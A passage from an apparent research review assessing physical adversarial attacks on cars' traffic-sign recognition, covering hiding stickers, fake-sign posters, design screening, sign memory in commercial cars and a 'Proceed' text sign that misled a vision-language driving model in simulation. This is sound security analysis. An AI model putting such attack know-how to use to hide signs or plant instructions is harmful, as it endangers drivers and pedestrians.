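wide. At a steady speed, D falls by the same amount in every frame, so the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s². A car sees the sign small for a long time and large only briefly.

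For example, a camera might show the sign 10 pixels wide at 40 metres, 20 pixels wide at 20 metres and 40 pixels wide at 10 metres. Sampling uniformly between 10 and 40 pixels would then take two thirds of the views from the last 10 metres of that 30-metre stretch, where the car spends only a third of its time.

The second flaw is that the range of sizes used in earlier attacks didn't take the car into account, so some of the optimisation goes into hiding the sign at distances where the car can't stop anyway. One pattern evidently can't work equally well at every size, since in a simulated test of RP2 the average success rate was 70.5% for a range of 30 to 100 pixels and 51.9% for a range of 30 to 416 pixels.

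Their own method, SysAdv, samples sizes in proportion to 1/s² and only between the braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector can find a clean sign. It can be added to any of the earlier attacks. These are the shares of runs in which the simulated car crossed the stop line with SysAdv:

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 100% | not counted | not counted |
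| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks scored 0% in all six cases, so the average rise is about 70 percentage points. Correcting only the sampling gave an average of 20%, and correcting only the range gave 28%. The 10% result also needed a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, like the one in RP2 for detectors.

SysAdv changes the views used in the optimisation but keeps the same mask, which limits the perturbation to the sign. An attack can therefore go from causing no missed stops to causing many without covering more of the sign. The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where it is easier to hide.

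Whether the original attacks fail also depends on how hard the car brakes. With gentler braking at 35 mph, the car needed 36 metres to stop, and the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Between 30 and 35 metres, YOLO v5 found the altered sign in only 3.9% of frames, but it found a clean sign in only 52.3%. Wang and colleagues list no clean-sign runs with gentler braking, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

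### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

For their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars with sign recognition, all 2023 or 2024 models. They keep the models anonymous but say the four come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both.

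The team tested the same three hiding attacks, computing each pattern on either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN with no knowledge of the cars' own models. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon sun. A hiding attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it, when the new limit starts to apply.

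Every car recognised the clean signs in all three runs. The table shows the number of successful attacks:

| Attack | Pattern computed on | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2 to 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |
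| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |

The attacks worked in two of the 30 combinations of car and sign, or 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. For stop signs alone, they worked in two of 12 combinations, or 16.7%.

The two successes show that someone with no knowledge of a car's software can hide a stop sign from the car using stickers designed for a public model. A high transfer rate between research models is evidently a poor predictor of which cars an attack will fool. RP2's success is especially surprising because its original transfer rate was only 18.9%. FTE had the highest original rate, 89.8%, and failed on every car tested, although Jia and colleagues had reported success on one unidentified commercial model.

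The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% may reflect differences in method as well as how much harder commercial systems are to attack. The earlier papers generally counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted drives. They also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. On the original models, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within 3 percentage points of the published rates, and their version of Zhao and colleagues' attack did better than the original.

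Three runs are also too few to show how reliable an attack is. The 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 100% for three successes in three runs, and 0% to 56% for none in three. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, since each drive already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. That is plausible for runs on the same roof on the same afternoon, but the light on another day could change the result.

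They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by the five brands on the list, although they tested one model each from four of them, so the share of cars with the tested systems could be much smaller.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory, and tested this with the cars parked. They showed a clean sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing the spot.

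Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because it ends at a particular place rather than after a fixed time. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack needs to work only once.

The team turned this into two measures. Suppose that the car can detect a clean sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and needs to see a sign for time t to store it. The approach then contains m = d ÷ (v·t) chances to store the sign. If researchers measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each of n equal stretches, the estimated rates for the whole approach are

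hiding: SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

appearing: SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The exponent accounts for the number of chances in each stretch. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks from 0 to 30 metres, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second. The transfer results are averages over six other detectors.

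| Attack | White-box, average over stretches | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over stretches | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 has a higher SysHA against other detectors than against YOLO v2, the detector it was designed for, because SysHA is a product and a low success rate in one distance range reduces it sharply. On YOLO v2, the stickers hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

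SysHA is probably too strict for a car that brakes by itself, because it counts stretches inside the braking distance, where a detection would come too late. If the car has one chance to detect the sign in each stretch, multiplying the rates for RP2 on YOLO v2 gives 0.7% over all 30 metres but 16% beyond 10 metres. The 16% is no evidence that the stickers work, because a clean sign would score 20% on the same calculation.

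Whether hiding or appearing attacks have the higher success rate also depends on the measure. In white-box tests of Zhao and colleagues' attacks, the hiding attack's average rate was about three times that of the appearing attack, but over a whole approach, the rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. In transfer tests, they were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

Because of the same effect, some improvements to appearing attacks add little over a whole approach. Placing one pattern inside another, as Zhao and colleagues did for their fake signs, raised RP2's average appearing rate by 22 percentage points, but raised the rate for a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

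Wang and colleagues used stickers for hiding attacks and whole-sign posters for appearing attacks. Because the attacker's goal changed along with the covered area, comparing the two doesn't show how area affects success. On the commercial cars, they tested only hiding attacks.

### Ten chances to detect a sign

The outdoor rates of Eykholt and colleagues' poster and stickers on YOLO v2 show what memory does to a difference in area. The poster hid the sign in 72.5% of frames and the stickers in 63.5%. Suppose that a car has ten independent chances to store the sign and that these rates apply to each chance. The attack has to succeed all ten times:

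- poster: 0.725¹⁰ ≈ 4.0%
- stickers: 0.635¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

The ratio of the poster's success rate to the stickers' rises from 1.14 to nearly 4, but both attacks now almost always fail. An appearing attack with a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent tries would fool the car on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches. With a 63.5% chance on each try, it would almost never fail.

Real frames are not independent, though, so an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. Suppose the poster hides the sign at 95% of chances on cloudy days and 50% on sunny days, and half of all days are cloudy. The average is still 72.5%, but the poster now hides the sign at all ten chances on about 30% of approaches, because it does so on 60% of cloudy-day approaches and almost no sunny-day ones. If the outcome were the same at all ten chances, the poster would hide the sign throughout 72.5% of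 approaches.

Treating the chances as independent therefore underestimates the attacker's success. SysHA also multiplies the chances together as if they were independent. Researchers can't determine from an average rate which attack works on more approaches. They would have to film many complete approaches in different conditions.

### What memory doesn't explain

Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor in the low success rate on commercial cars, but their results show that it can't be the only one. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which did not store signs, while two attacks hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time, even though that car stored signs. The low transfer rate probably also reflects differences between the cars' models and the public ones.

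The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would at normal speeds on the three cars with memory. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph because that was the parking structure's speed limit. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding in each one-second interval, the formula gives a success rate of about 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

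Map data probably doesn't explain the failures, because the researchers had put the signs up temporarily on a roof and no map would have listed them.

Memory also complicates attacks that change a sign's label, which was the original aim of the RP2 posters and stickers. If a car keeps the first label it stores, the attack has to work while the car is still far from the sign. If a new label replaces the old one, the result for a speed limit depends on the last stretch before the sign. For a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternately or together. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars.

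### Altered speed limits on a production car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had much more success with a commercial system, but they screened their signs first. They used speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no others. They computed patterns on classifiers they had trained themselves, used a mask to confine the changes to the sign, and kept the changes to shades of grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage.

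The team expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool an unknown system. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. They ran the photographs through a second classifier and kept the roughly 100 designs that fooled it in more than 90% of the positions where it classified the clean sign correctly. They chose by hand which of these to print.

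Researchers set up full-size prints on a test track in Israel and drove a car past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign recognition, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

The 40% is a share of signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so it doesn't give the chance that a new design would work. It also depends on how the team classified the car's reactions. They counted a success when the system froze for about a minute, as it sometimes did, and a failure when the car displayed no sign, although a hiding attack on a stop sign would aim for that result.

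The 2019 test by Morgulis and colleagues is still important for judging the 6.67% in the later study. Wang and colleagues tried one pattern for each combination of attack, surrogate model and type of sign, but an attacker can screen many designs and reprint one that works. Morgulis and colleagues tested prints that covered the whole sign, like posters, but no stickers, so we don't know whether screening would help a smaller pattern as much.

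### Fake signs on two commercial systems

The highest success rate on commercial cars comes from an appearing attack. In November 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported that fake signs generated with its DiffSign method fooled two commercial systems in 97% of runs. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other displayed a warning of children crossing. Each scenario had ten runs, so the 97% probably reflects one failure in 30 or 40 runs.

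The researchers placed the fakes directly in front of the car and to the side. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so a success couldn't carry over into the next run. They did not test stop signs on the cars, partly because one of the two cars couldn't recognise them.

The gap between this 97% and the 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the prediction that memory makes appearing attacks easier, but the cars, signs and methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. DiffSign patterns also transfer unusually well between research models. In outdoor tests, DiffSign's fake stop sign fooled six other detectors in an average of about 90% of frames, ranging from 64% to 100% depending on the detector.

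The attacker in this case has no real sign to alter and can use the whole 60 by 60 centimetre poster. The result shows that a physical pattern can reliably fool commercial systems when the attacker can choose its colours, shape and position, but it doesn't measure how well stickers would hide a stop sign.

DiffSign tested its fake stop sign on a full driving system only in simulation, with the PASS platform that Wang and colleagues had used in 2023. The car stopped for this sign in all ten runs but never for Zhao and colleagues' fake sign, which the detector recognised only from close by, too late for the planner to act on it. A single detection may still be enough to make a sign appear on a dashboard.

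*Dynamic Deception* reports a similar failure. Detectors often labelled the patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts as stop signs, yet in several of these cases the car did not stop. The paper leaves the cause to future work. The attack worked best when several pedestrians took part, and the paper suggests that they could walk at the car's speed to keep the patterns in view for longer.

Lighting can also determine whether an attack changes how a car drives. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested patterns placed on the road surface in the CARLA simulator. The patterns stopped three driving agents, but only after the researchers matched the patterns to the simulator's lighting. Changes in light pose the same problem for stickers on stop signs.

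### Other safeguards and public roads

Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that a self-driving car that fails to detect a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. This would make a hidden sign less dangerous, but only if the car sees the other vehicle early enough, and the article cites no test of how often it would. This safeguard also doesn't help a driver who relies on a dashboard display, the function that Wang and colleagues tested.

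Some newer driving models can read text in a scene, so an attacker can use written instructions. Ismail describes an attack from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a sign with the word "Proceed" led a model that combined images and language to cross an occupied pedestrian crossing. The team tested its attacks in simulation and on a miniature robotic car. The sign's colours affected whether the attack worked. People can read the words too, so unlike a sticker attack, this one doesn't depend on the driver and the model seeing different things.

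The commercial-car results all come from signs that researchers made and set up. They show what an attack can do to particular cars, but not how often people alter signs on public roads or how often those changes cause cars to misread the signs.
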